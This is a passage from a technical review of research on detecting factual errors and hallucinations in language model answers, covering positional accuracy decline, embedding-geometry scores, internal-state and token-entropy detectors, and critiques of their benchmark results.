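*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) measured how accuracy changes with a fact's position in an answer. The researchers gave 16 open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, 600 prompts that each requested five facts about a topic. The models got the first fact right 51.3% of the time and the fifth 30.1% of the time. The researchers also asked each question separately, but their main results don't show whether accuracy also fell from the first question to the fifth in that setting. If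 the questions at the start of each list were easier, that would explain part of the decline.

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic rise in false claims towards the end of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to questions about subjects without Wikipedia pages. This result covers answers of up to about 12 claims, because there were too few longer answers to draw conclusions from. Llama 2's biographies averaged 44 claims, so both findings may be right.

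Unfaithful statements can also cluster at the end of an answer. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) divided long summaries into fifths and used an entailment check to score how well the source document supported each part. For Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of 8,000-token documents, the average score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Mistral 7B showed no consistent decline. Scores for summaries written by people dipped in the middle and then recovered, which suggests that the late decline isn't inherent to summaries.

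Contradictions follow a different pattern in fiction. *Lost in Stories* (2026) reports that, across eight models, long stories typically establish a fact 15% to 30% of the way through and contradict it at 40% to 60%. Some delay is inevitable because a contradiction has to come after the statement it conflicts with, but these contradictions were not concentrated at the end of the stories.

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested the newest models in this group of studies in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*. They gave more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, six tasks whose long answers a program can compute exactly, such as multiplying matrices. The models were more accurate early in their answers than late. This extends the pattern to models from late 2025, but only for computable answers. None of these studies tested whether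 it also holds for these newer models' statements about people and events.

### Running out of facts or building on errors

Later claims could be less accurate for several reasons. An early error might lead to others, the length of the text might itself make accuracy harder to maintain, or the model might start with the facts it learned best and then run out of them. Zhao and colleagues tested all three explanations on GPT-4o's biographies.

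Researchers tested whether errors spread by changing a correct detail in the opening sentence of a biography, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and having the model continue from there. The share of supported claims in the second sentence fell from 92.0% to 91.5%. Across all sentences after the first, it rose from 90.8% to 91.2%. In unaltered biographies, an unsupported claim made the next one slightly more likely to be unsupported, but the effect did not extend to later claims.

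One experiment tested the effect of length by requesting a 200-word section on a person's career after a section of varying length on their early life. Lengthening the first section from 100 to about 400 words barely changed the accuracy of the second, which went from 92.5% to 92.3%.

To test the third explanation, the researchers compared 400 words on one part of a life with 400 words split equally between two parts. They combined answers so that both conditions covered the same parts equally. Splitting the words raised the share of supported claims by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points, including a rise from 82.5% to 85.4% for early life and personal life. This fits the idea that a model runs out of reliable facts about a narrow subject, although the evidence comes from one model and the researchers could not observe which facts it had learned.

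Amit and colleagues found that earlier errors had much stronger effects. When 15% of the preceding items in an answer were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time. Their scoring may exaggerate this, because it compares answers with the correct sequence position by position. In one task, the model must write the complement of a DNA sequence, replacing A with T, C with G and vice versa. The complement of AACGT is TTGCA. If the model leaves out one T and writes TGCA, only its first letter counts as correct.

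They therefore also ran an experiment, editing a model's earlier DNA letters and having it write the next one again. Introducing errors made the next letter less likely to be correct. Fixing errors made it more likely to be correct, but the effect was smaller. Errors across the whole preceding answer had about twice the effect of errors in the last ten letters. Length also had its own effect, 95% of which had appeared by about the 67th letter. Adjusting for earlier errors reduced the estimated effect of length only from 0.50 to 0.43, so errors did not account for most of it.

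The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their results. Zhao and colleagues introduced one false detail, which had little bearing on the rest of the biography. Amit and colleagues could change many items in a sequence where the model has to track its position. Accumulated error is therefore a good explanation for long computed answers, while running out of facts better fits biographies.

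Runs of correct or incorrect claims don't by themselves show topic drift. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that accuracy rose to 57% after four correct claims in a row and fell to 24% after three incorrect ones. But half of their topics came from heavily viewed Wikipedia pages and half from rarely viewed ones, so a run of correct claims may simply mean that the model is more accurate on that topic.

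Position alone is a poor guide to which claims are false. In GPT-4o's unaltered biographies, 2.9% of claims in the first sentence lacked support, compared with 9.2% of later claims. If a checker flagged every later claim, more than 90% of the claims it flagged would be supported.

Comparing the lengths of different answers may be more useful. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones, and that simple length statistics often matched or beat more complex error detectors. This is a reason to doubt a complex detector's good results until someone has compared it with a word count.

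### Measuring distance from the subject

Topic drift in the narrower sense needs no truth labels. A program converts the prompt and each sentence of the answer into embeddings. If q is the embedding of the prompt and eᵢ that of sentence i, it can compute two distances:

distance from the previous sentence = 1 − cos(eᵢ, eᵢ₋₁)

distance from the prompt = 1 − cos(eᵢ, q).

Measuring the cosine distance between each sentence and the previous one detects sudden changes of subject but can miss gradual ones. Suppose the first sentence's embedding is 15 degrees away from the prompt's, and each later sentence turns another 15 degrees in the same direction. Each later sentence is only 0.03 from the one before it, but the sixth is at right angles to the prompt, a distance of 1. Measuring each sentence's distance from the prompt detects this drift, but it also penalises answers that develop a subject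 appropriately.

Single sentences can also be misleading. "She died in 1979" belongs in a biography of Payne-Gaposchkin but mentions neither her name nor astronomy. Comparing groups of two or three sentences reduces this problem but locates a change less precisely. Both methods need a threshold, preferably chosen by measuring good answers to similar questions.

ONTOS, a self-published prototype, uses embedding distances of this kind to flag drift. Nobody has tested it independently, so it illustrates the method but isn't evidence that the method finds errors.

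A necessary explanation can look like drift. Suppose someone asks how Payne-Gaposchkin worked out what stars are made of. A good answer might include the sentences "At high temperatures, atoms lose electrons" and "An atom that has lost an electron absorbs different colours of light." Both are true, and the answer needs them because she had to allow for this effect when she estimated how much of each element a star contained. But they share almost no vocabulary with the question and would probably be far from it in embedding space. The false sentence "Payne-Gaposchkin found that stars are made mostly of iron" would probably be much closer.

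*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) provides some evidence from programming that a large embedding distance does not always mean an error. The researchers altered coding prompts step by step, first hiding the function's name and then adding jargon, and measured how far the model's explanation moved from its original version. Over half of the explanations that moved by 0.30 or more still accompanied code that passed the original tests. A drift alarm set at 0.30 would have flagged all of these explanations, although the study compared versions of an explanation rather than sentences within one answer.

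A topic-drift detector may find almost nothing in biographies. Zhao and colleagues skipped the usual step of filtering irrelevant claims because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the responses. Yet 5% to 10% of the claims in GPT-4o's biographies lacked support, depending on the length requested.

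## Comparing an answer with its question in embedding space

Topic-drift detectors use embeddings to measure how far a text has moved from its prompt, but embeddings also allow finer comparisons. If a source document is available, a program can check whether an answer lies closer to the source or to the question. Otherwise, it can check whether the answer lies in the direction where good answers usually lie. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) proposes a score for each case. Marín revised the preprint several times in the first half of 2026, and the May version reports weaker results than the early ones.

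The scores are based on the idea that different errors affect an answer's embedding differently. An unfaithful answer should stay near the question instead of moving towards the source. A confabulation, in Marín's sense, introduces something foreign, such as the claim that FDIC stands for "Federal Department of Inflation Control" instead of "Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation". A within-frame error changes only a detail, such as saying that the FDIC insures US bank deposits up to $500,000 when the limit is $250,000. Marín expects embeddings to reveal unfaithful answers and confabulations but not within-frame errors.

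### Similar use, opposite meaning

Antonyms show why an encoder can place a true statement and a false one close together. People write "hot" and "cold" in much the same sentences because both describe temperature. In *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, Korun (2026) sorted the word embeddings of 11 language models into 40 clusters per model and checked 231 pairs of antonyms. Pairs that shared a cluster had cosine similarities of about 0.65 to 0.75, compared with 0.40 to 0.50 for pairs in different clusters.

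Those are embeddings of single words, while Marín's scores use embeddings of whole texts, but both kinds reflect usage. Korun also divides hallucinations into three types, which differ from Marín's. Korun cautions that the measurements describe the structure of embeddings rather than truth, so a word can be firmly within a cluster and still be wrong.

### The angle ratio

To compute the first score, a program encodes the question q, the source c and the answer r separately and scales each embedding to length 1. The three embeddings are then points on a sphere. The angle θ between any two of them is the arccosine of their cosine similarity. The Semantic Grounding Index, which Marín first proposed in *Semantic Grounding Index* (2025), is

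SGI = θ(r, q) / θ(r, c).

An answer 60 degrees from the question and 40 degrees from the source has a ratio of 1.5, so it is closer to the source. If the two angles are swapped, the ratio is 0.67, which is a warning that the model may have ignored the source.

Marín uses angles because they obey the triangle inequality: no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together. This limits the values the ratio can take:

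|θ(q, c)/θ(r, c) − 1| ≤ SGI ≤ θ(q, c)/θ(r, c) + 1.

Suppose an answer is 60 degrees from the source. If the question and source are 20 degrees apart, the ratio must fall between 0.67 and 1.33. If they are 80 degrees apart, it can be anywhere from 0.33 to 2.33. The ratio can therefore vary little when the question resembles the source, which limits how well it can separate good answers from bad ones. The 2025 results fit this explanation. When Marín divided the questions into thirds by their angle to the source, AUROC rose from 0.72 in the lowest third to 0.83 in the highest. AUROC was also higher for long answers (0.89) than for short ones (0.77).

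Even with a source document, the ratio would probably miss within-frame errors, although an early version of the 2026 preprint claims that it could catch them. Suppose the document states the $250,000 deposit limit and the answer is "$500,000". The answer is unfaithful to the document, but the correct and incorrect answers are both about the deposit limit, so they lie at nearly the same angle from the question and at nearly the same angle from the document. Catching the error requires comparing the two figures, which an angle between whole texts does not do.

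### The direction score

The other score needs no source, but it does need a reference set of questions with answers known to be good. For each reference pair, the program subtracts the question's embedding from the answer's and scales the result to length 1, which gives the direction from question to answer. It then averages these directions and scales the average to length 1 to get the reference direction μ. The Directional Grounding Index of a new answer is

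Γ = δ · μ, where δ = (r − q) / ‖r − q‖.

The score is the cosine between the new answer's direction and the reference direction. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a low value suggests that the answer may contain a factual error.

In a two-dimensional example (embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions), the question is at (1, 0) and the reference direction is (−0.6, 0.8). For an answer at (0.6, 0.8), r − q is (−0.4, 0.8), which scales to unit length as about (−0.45, 0.89), and Γ is 0.98. An answer at (0.6, −0.8) is just as far from the question, so distance alone could not separate the two answers, but its Γ is −0.45.

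The example also shows how a within-frame error can go undetected. If the answer at (0.6, 0.8) names Canberra, the same sentence with Sydney instead might be at (0.64, 0.77), and its score would also round to 0.98.

### Results on errors written to order

Marín's largest test used HaluEval, a 2023 benchmark that supplies a source passage with each question. Its creators instructed a language model to write the false answers. The ratio reached a mean AUROC of 0.805 across five encoders. Plain cosine similarity did better, reaching 0.941.

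An AUROC of 0.805 can still mean many false alarms. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the good answers, the ratio detected 38% of the false ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers were false, that threshold would produce 38 correct flags and 45 false alarms.

The table behind the 0.805 also has a problem, because it repeats figures from the 2025 paper, some under different names. In 2025 the encoder MiniLM had an AUROC of 0.824, with mean ratios of 1.203 for good answers and 0.856 for false ones. The 2026 table gives exactly these figures for another encoder, sentence-t5-large, and gives MiniLM the 2025 average over all five encoders. The other three encoders' figures are identical to every decimal place, although the stated sample size doubled from 5,000 to 10,000. The overall mean is almost unchanged from 0.806 in 2025, but the agreement among encoders is weak evidence until someone reruns the test.

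The two papers also report effects in opposite directions. In the 2025 paper, HaluEval's false answers were closer to the question than the correct ones were. Marín called this "semantic laziness" and speculated that a model unsure how to use its source falls back on the wording of the question. In the May 2026 version's paired test, the false answers were farther from the question than the correct ones. HaluEval is poorly suited to studying what unsure models do, because its false answers came from a model that was instructed to write them.

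That instruction matters for every detector tested on such a benchmark, because a model told to invent a plausible falsehood may write in a recognisable manner, and a detector can learn to detect that manner instead of the falsehood. The direction score seemed to do this. In an early version of the 2026 preprint, its AUROC was 0.99 on HaluEval's questions and 0.68 on its dialogues when the reference answers came from the same set. With reference answers from the dialogues, its AUROC on the questions fell to 0.38. The reference directions of the datasets were nearly at right angles, with a mean cosine of −0.07. Marín concluded that the score had detected how a model writes when told to lie about a given kind of subject.

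However, the reference direction comes only from good answers. If it changes from one dataset to another, good answers in the two datasets lie in different directions from their questions, regardless of where the false answers lie. Replies in a conversation and answers to quiz questions could easily differ in this way. Marín accepts that a real difference between domains could explain the result. A better test of the bias is to try the same kind of detector on human-written false answers.

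### False answers written by a person

In the early versions of the preprint, the direction score detected such answers with an AUROC of 0.958 on 142 examples from finance, medicine and law, and one version called the detection of confabulations "production-ready". The examples were redefined terms, invented institutions and made-up mechanisms, all written to be typical confabulations, so they contained the foreign material that the score is supposed to detect.

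The May version uses 212 human-written false answers and reports a weaker result. In its paired test, the detector is given a false answer and the correct answer to the same question and must identify the false one, so guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy fell from 88–97% on HaluEval to 69–78% on the human-written answers. It was 87.8% in domains with declarative answers and 56.9% in template-like domains. This difference fits the same-structure argument, since two answers that fill the same template differ in very few words.

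The drop is good evidence that results on HaluEval overstate how well these methods work elsewhere. It is less clear how much of the drop comes from the instruction to lie, because the human-written set also has different questions. One person wrote all 212 false answers, so that person's habits could have made them easier or harder to detect than the errors models make without being told to.

Even the lower figures probably overstate how well a detector would work in actual use, where it has no correct answer to compare with the one it is checking. Suppose a detector gives the correct answer to one question a suspicion score of 0.2 and the false answer 0.3. For a second question, it gives the correct answer 0.6 and the false one 0.7. It passes the paired test both times. But the correct answer to the second question scores higher than the false answer to the first, so the AUROC is 0.75,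 and any threshold that flags both false answers also flags a correct one. Some questions produce higher scores than others, which affects a threshold but not a paired test, because the paired test only compares answers to the same question.

Comparing two answers doesn't help every kind of detector. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge the science answers in *ReFACT*, its F1 was 0.67 on single answers but 0.53 when it compared a correct answer with its altered version, and its accuracy fell from 67% to 60%. GPT-4o reads the answers instead of measuring angles between their embeddings, so this is little evidence about embedding methods, but it shows that paired and single-answer results are not interchangeable.

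### TruthfulQA and the style of true answers

TruthfulQA contains 817 questions about common misconceptions, with true and false answers written by people. For example, a false answer might attribute the seasons to the Earth's changing distance from the Sun instead of the tilt of its axis. The dataset has no source passages, so the ratio can't be computed. The table gives the AUROC of the other methods.

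| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of question and answer | 0.365 |
| Entailment between question and answer | 0.311 |
| Direction score, tested on held-out answers | 0.535 |
| Classifier trained on the embeddings | 0.731 |

The cosine and entailment scores both carry a reversed signal. False answers tended to be closer to the question than true ones, so flagging close answers as false would have raised the cosine AUROC from 0.365 to 0.635. Reversing the entailment score would give an AUROC of 0.689. Only the direction score is near chance, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.473 to 0.600, so it could still carry a weak signal.

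Marín attributes the reversed cosine signal and the classifier's 0.731 to style. TruthfulQA's true answers tend to be longer and more hedged than its false ones. A longer answer includes more material that is not in the question, which moves its embedding further from the question's. If this is right, a detector that used the reversed signal would penalise short, direct answers and do badly wherever the true answers are the short ones.

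The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Marín points out that the direction score finds almost nothing when its reference answers come from other questions, in which case it should not pick up the style difference. But that score is a single number, while the classifier can weigh all 768 numbers in an embedding, so the classifier might use information that the score omits. Rewriting the answers to match in length and tone and then rerunning the classifier would test the explanation directly.

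The entailment result has a different weakness. The model compared each answer with the question instead of with evidence. "What is the capital of Australia?" makes no claim, so it neither supports nor contradicts "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The low score is therefore not evidence against using entailment to check answers against a source. The figure is also unstable, since the March version of the preprint gives 0.539 for entailment on the same 817 pairs, which is above chance instead of below it.

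### Expert answers and biographies

Marín's March version also tests the direction score on three sets of answers that people had annotated for other purposes. The most favourable result comes from ExpertQA, where specialists in 32 fields judged individual claims. On 900 pairs, the direction score reached an AUROC of 0.695 (confidence interval 0.654 to 0.738). Entailment scored 0.452, but its input was again only the question and the answer, without the evidence the method requires.

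An AUROC of 0.695 is too weak to judge an answer wrong, though it might help to decide which answers to check more closely. It is also well below the 0.958 on confabulations that a person wrote for the test.

The score did worst on WikiBio, a set of biographies written by GPT-3. Its AUROC on 102 pairs was 0.581, with a confidence interval of 0.416 to 0.695, which includes 0.5, the value expected by chance. Entailment did better, at 0.712. Marín attributes the low AUROC to WikiBio's labels, which mix confabulations with within-frame errors because annotators marked any wrong detail as a major inaccuracy.

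The wrong reference answers can reverse the score. With a reference direction from WikiBio, it had an AUROC of 0.288 on ExpertQA and 0.200 on FELM, a smaller set of answers about general knowledge and writing. Someone who calibrated it on biographies and then used it on specialist questions would mostly flag correct answers. The reference direction from ExpertQA carried over to FELM with an AUROC of 0.822, while the one from FELM had an AUROC of 0.653 on ExpertQA. A user would therefore need labelled false answers of the right kind, as well as good ones, to test whether a reference set works.

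### An independent test of similarity to the source

Most of the evidence for the two scores comes from Marín, who invented them. Groundlens, a tool that implements both, bases them on Marín's papers. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) is the nearest thing to an independent check, but it tests the similarity between an answer and its source and does not involve the question.

Sinha set thresholds to catch about 95% of the false answers in each dataset, then counted how many correct answers they flagged. The main detector combined embedding similarity with entailment and a comparison of individual words.

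| Dataset | False answers | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Correct answers swapped between questions | 0% |
| HaluEval | Written by ChatGPT | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Written by several models | 88% |
| WikiBio | Written by GPT-3 | 50% |

Swapped answers are easy to detect because they belong to another question. The combined detector did not work on HaluEval, and embedding similarity alone did no better, with either a small open encoder or OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. With a looser threshold, the combined detector caught 81% of HaluEval's false answers but also flagged 90% of the correct ones.

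These results are hard to reconcile with the 0.941 that Marín reports for cosine similarity on the same benchmark. The score evidently depends on which texts the detector compares and how the researcher samples and prepares them, so a single figure for "embedding similarity" on HaluEval is of very little use to a prospective user.

When asked to judge the same kind of answers, GPT-4o-mini caught 67% of the false ones and flagged 7% of the correct ones. Sinha estimates that the embedding-based detector would have had to flag about 78% of correct answers to catch the same share of false ones.

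Sinha presents HaluEval's false answers as real hallucinations, in contrast with the swapped ones. A language model did write them, but it was told to produce errors. RAGTruth is stronger evidence on this point because it covers six models and three kinds of task, and the false-alarm rate was between 85% and 90% for every task. The 50% figure for WikiBio is the least certain because 92% of the set's 238 texts contain errors, which leaves only about 19 correct texts to base it on.

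Sinha's reading of WikiBio is also hard to reconcile with Marín's. In a sample of 30 texts, 73% of the errors were biographical facts absent from the source, such as invented awards and wrong dates. Sinha considers these errors easier to detect, and they did lie farther from the source than correct texts did. But biographies often mention awards, so an invented one could move an answer away from its source without moving it in an unusual direction from the question. That would explain both results, but neither researcher tested it.

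### Whether within-frame errors can be separated

Under the March version's definition, no data could refute the claim that embeddings can't reveal within-frame errors. That version uses geometry to separate confabulations from within-frame errors, so an error can always count as a confabulation if the score detects it and as a within-frame error if it doesn't. The ExpertQA result might seem to be counterevidence, because the score detected some of the claims that experts had marked false, but Marín would reply that those errors were confabulations.

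Testing the claim requires someone to sort the errors by reading them before anyone computes a score. The claim has no general proof and rests on experiments, and TruthfulQA is not an ideal test because its true and false answers often differ in length and wording as well as in truth. An encoder may also have learned enough from text about Australia to place "Canberra" slightly nearer than "Sydney" to a question about the country's capital.

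The 474 *ReFACT* answers in which Wang and colleagues swapped a term would be a stricter test, because each has a correct version of nearly the same length and style. If the direction score, computed with reference answers from other questions, could distinguish the correct answer from the altered one in a large share of these pairs, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

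## Reading signals from inside the model and from repeated answers

An encoder receives only the finished text. When a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", it may have given "Canberra" almost the same probability, but the sentence doesn't show this. The numbers a model computes while writing can differ between two answers with the same structure, so the same-structure argument doesn't rule out a detector that uses those numbers. Such a detector still depends on what the model has learned. If the model learned in training that Sydney is the capital, its internal state may look the same as it does for a true answer.

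Token probabilities are the easiest of these numbers to get. Most interfaces to rented models can return the log-probabilities of about 20 candidate tokens at each position (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026, *HALT*). Reading hidden states and attention weights requires a copy of the model. A hidden state is the list of numbers a layer holds for one token (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B), and an attention weight is how much a layer draws on one token when updating another.

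Someone without access to the internals of the model that wrote an answer can run the answer through an open model and read that model's internal signals instead. These signals reflect what the open model has learned, which may be more or less than the original model learned. A sampling-agreement check needs no special access, but the user pays for every extra answer.

### Separating falsehood from other faults

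A detector that separates right answers from wrong ones may respond to something other than falsehood, such as hesitant wording. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) varied the possible faults separately to find out what three internal scores respond to. They used questions with numerical answers: products of two whole numbers, years of historical events, and how often a word appears in a list. Every response followed the same template, as in "The answer to 'What is 4 x 3?' is 12." They then altered the correct responses in five ways.

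| Alteration | Example for 4 x 3 | Does it add a factual error? |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | The response gives 15 | Yes |
| Under-confidence | The response gives "maybe 12" | No |
| Irrelevance | The response is correct, but the prompt asked for 27 x 59 | No |
| Incoherence | The response appears twice, first with 11 and then with 12 | Yes, in one of the two sentences |
| Incompleteness | The response stops before the number | No |

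The researchers ran each prompt and response through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and recorded its hidden states and attention weights at all 32 layers. For a text of m tokens, stack the hidden states from one layer as the rows of a matrix H. The product G = HHᵀ then holds the dot product of every pair of rows, and its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₘ describe how far the rows spread out in m independent directions. The first two scores are

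hidden score = (1/m) · Σ log λᵢ

matrix entropy = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ, where qᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + … + λₘ).

The hidden score measures how widely a text's hidden states spread, and matrix entropy measures how evenly they spread across directions. Suppose a text has two tokens whose hidden states have length 1. If the hidden states are at right angles, both eigenvalues are 1, the hidden score is 0 and the matrix entropy is 0.69. If their cosine similarity is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, the hidden score falls to −0.51 and the matrix entropy falls to 0.33.

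The attention score is the average of log aⱼⱼ, where aⱼⱼ is the attention weight from token j to itself. The average covers all tokens and all of a layer's attention heads, which are parallel units with their own weights. For all three scores, a higher value counts as more suspect. The table gives each score's AUROC for the most severe version of each alteration, with the three subjects pooled.

| Score | Incorrectness | Under-confidence | Irrelevance | Incoherence | Incompleteness |
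|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Attention score | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

All three scores detect irrelevant responses well, but they detect wrong numbers barely better than chance, even when the numbers are far off. Matrix entropy finds every repeated, inconsistent response, but the other two scores nearly always rank these as safer than correct ones. Each score also tends to flag correct responses that are hedged. On multiplication alone, their AUROC was 0.99 for hedged correct answers and 0.86 to 0.92 for the largest errors.

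The last two columns may mostly reflect length, since repeating a response makes it longer and cutting it off makes it shorter. The longer texts look safer and the shorter ones more suspect on the hidden and attention scores, and the reverse is true for matrix entropy. The formulas may explain this pattern. Matrix entropy can't exceed log m, so a longer text can have a higher value. The hidden score is an average per token, and a repeated token adds little new spread. Each token's attention weights sum to 1, and that total is spread over more tokens late in a long text, so a token's weight on itself may be smaller there. The experiment didn't hold length constant, so a word count might have detected these two faults equally well.

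### Differences between subjects

The scores detect factual errors better within one subject. For the largest errors, the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.92 on multiplication, 0.69 on history and 0.53 on counting. The attention score's AUROCs were 0.86, 0.75 and 0.65, in the same order. Pooling the subjects lowers these figures because the scores differ more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. A threshold that suits multiplication could flag nearly all the history answers or almost none.

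Even these figures are optimistic, because each is the highest score across all 32 layers, and anyone using the detector would have to choose a layer in advance. The best layers for detecting errors were 30 and 31 for multiplication but mostly 14 to 16 for history. Picking the best of 32 results also tends to produce a score above 0.5 even when the detector does no better than chance, so the 0.53 on counting may come only from this selection.

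Yeats and colleagues largely removed the differences between subjects by comparing each response with altered versions of itself. They added −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the response and computed the score f for each of the six new versions. The normalised score is

f* = (f − μ) / σ,

where μ is the average score of the altered versions and σ is their standard deviation. If the answer is 12, the altered versions give 7, 10, 11, 13, 14 and 17, which are all wrong. A correct answer should score lower than its altered versions. If the answer is 13, one of the versions gives 12, so the original should no longer stand out as the lowest. All the versions share a subject and nearly all their wording, so their effects on the score largely cancel out.

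With this change, the AUROC for the smallest errors, with subjects pooled, rose from 0.56 to 0.96 for the hidden score, from 0.55 to 0.96 for matrix entropy, and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the attention score. These are again the results at the best layer. The method also requires a program that can find the answer within the response and vary it. This is easy for a number, but for "Sydney" the program would need a list of other cities, and it is hard to say what the neighbours of an invented career would be.

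The comparison tests which of several candidates best fits what the model has learned, so it draws on stored facts, as the same-structure argument requires. It may therefore do worse on a model's own mistakes. The researchers wrote the false answers and fed them to the model, which they consider a reasonable substitute because the model can't distinguish them from its own output. But a model that would have answered 12 is likely to process 15 differently than a model that generated 15 itself.

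An alternative to fixed formulas is to train a classifier, called a probe, on the hidden states to detect errors in the model's own output. In slides for a talk on the same work, Yeats and colleagues report results for tool calls, the commands a model writes to operate other software. In one example, a model asked for random numbers between 0 and 100 writes `numpy.random.rand(100)`, a valid command that produces 100 numbers between 0 and 1. Across 15 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, probes detected incorrect calls with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.92. Hidden states can evidently carry information about errors even when the output is valid in form, though training a probe requires labelled examples.

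### Attention to a supplied document

Attention weights can also help detect unfaithful answers, since they show how strongly a response draws on the prompt. Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) used them to build a detector called TOHA, described in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*. TOHA treats every token as a point and sets the distance between two tokens to 1 minus the attention weight between them. It then finds the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every response token to the prompt, either directly or through other response tokens. The score is this total length divided by the number of response tokens.

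Suppose a response has two tokens. The first gives a weight of 0.7 to a word in the prompt, and the second gives a weight of 0.6 to the first token. Each link's length is one minus its weight, so the lengths are 0.3 and 0.4, and the score is their average, 0.35. If the first token had given the prompt a weight of only 0.2, its link would be 0.8 long and the score would be 0.6. A higher score means weaker ties to the prompt. TOHA computes this score for separate attention heads and averages the scores of up to ten of them, choosing the heads that best separate faithful from unfaithful answers in a small labelled set.

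With Mistral 7B, TOHA reached an AUROC of 0.96 on SQuAD and 0.89 on CoQA, two sets of questions about supplied passages. It did worse on long answers (0.76) and on two sets of summaries (0.60 and 0.66). On one of the summary sets, using the highest uncertainty at any single token worked better (0.71).

These results measure faithfulness to the document rather than truth. A response that copies an error from it will probably pass, and a correct fact added from memory could raise the score.

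### Token probabilities over the course of an answer

A model is uncertain about its next token when it spreads probability over many candidates. The usual measure is entropy,

h = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the candidate tokens and p is the probability of each. A common error detector averages h over the answer, but one very uncertain token can disappear in the average. A biography might be uncertain only at the digits of a birth year.

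The Calibrated Entropy Score, from Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, therefore also uses the highest entropy in the answer. The researchers first collect token entropies from reference answers. F(x) is the share of those entropies that are no higher than x. The score of a new answer is

√(F(mean entropy) × F(highest entropy)).

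If the mean is higher than 60% of the reference entropies and the maximum is higher than 99%, the score is √(0.60 × 0.99), or 0.77. Ideally, the reference answers should be correct, but a version that used all answers without labels did just as well.

On eight sets of questions, this version had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.74 for answers by GPT-4o-mini. It beat mean entropy on five of the eight sets, but never by more than 0.02. Villani and colleagues used the same answers to build the reference and to test the score, although this probably matters little for a version that ignores labels.

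The researchers also prove that the score's error rates fall towards zero as answers get longer. But the proof assumes that token entropies are independent and that false answers have higher entropy, and the second assumption is in doubt. In a typical experiment, the cumulative entropy curves of true and false answers were at most 10 percentage points apart. The researchers acknowledge that the score can't detect errors a model makes with high probability, for example after training on incorrect data. Loops have near-zero entropy, so they would also lower the mean entropy and make an answer look safer.

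HALT, the detector that Shapiro and colleagues propose, keeps the probabilities in the order of the text. At each position, it takes the log-probabilities of 20 tokens and five other measures, such as the entropy among the tokens the language model didn't choose. A small recurrent network processes this series in both directions, and the score comes from the 15% of positions where the network's response is largest.

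The researchers trained HALT on about 60,000 labelled answers and tested it on ten kinds of task, including summarization, question answering and mathematics. The labels cover factual errors, unfaithful answers and faulty reasoning. The researchers report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for bad and good answers, so a detector can't score well by flagging everything. HALT scored 0.67 over the whole test set, compared with 0.43 for the best method that reduced each series to summary statistics.

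HALT could still have learned from properties of the answers visible without the probabilities, such as length. To check, the researchers trained a text classifier on the same answers. It scored 0.62, so the probabilities added about 0.05. HALT and the classifier scored about the same on chat (0.60 each) and similarly on question answering (0.74 and 0.71). HALT's lead was much larger on general knowledge (0.77 to 0.53), but that comparison is less reliable because the researchers had only 12 correct answers of this kind when they selected the model and its threshold. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT.

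In these tests, most of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B processed came from other sources. HALT therefore measured how unlikely the text was under Llama rather than how uncertain its writer was. When Llama generated the answers itself, HALT's AUROC was 0.90 on SQuAD, 0.65 on CoQA and 0.59 on a set of one-sentence summaries.

### What hidden states add to the text

*HIVE* (Zhao, Yu and Zhao, 2026) makes a similar comparison for hidden states in diffusion language models, which revise a whole draft over a series of passes instead of writing from left to right. The method records hidden states during the last eight passes, and a trained selector picks 16 combinations of pass and layer. A second language model, Qwen2.5 7B, receives the hidden states from those combinations along with the question and the answer, and judges whether the answer is wrong.

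As a control, the researchers trained the same Qwen model on the same labelled answers but gave it only the text. Across two diffusion models and three sets of short factual questions, the control averaged an AUROC of 0.864 and HIVE averaged 0.895. The gain from hidden states ranged from 1.73 to 4.60 points (hundredths of AUROC) and averaged 3.15. The researchers tested hidden states alone in only one setting, where AUROC was 0.848 with hidden states, 0.885 with text and 0.924 with both.

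Qwen has learned many facts and can use them to judge the answer, so the text-only result is not evidence for structural signals. It shows why a detector's total score is a poor measure of the value of its internal signal. If the researchers had reported only HIVE's score of 0.895, readers might have attributed all of it to the hidden states.

The 3.15 points also warrant caution. They come from single training runs, and Qwen supplied the initial labels as well as serving as the detector, so its labeling errors could carry over to its detection. The labels count incomplete, irrelevant and false answers all as hallucinations. Since the scores that Yeats and colleagues tested responded more strongly to irrelevance than to falsehood, some of HIVE's gain could come from detecting irrelevant answers.

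### Asking the model again

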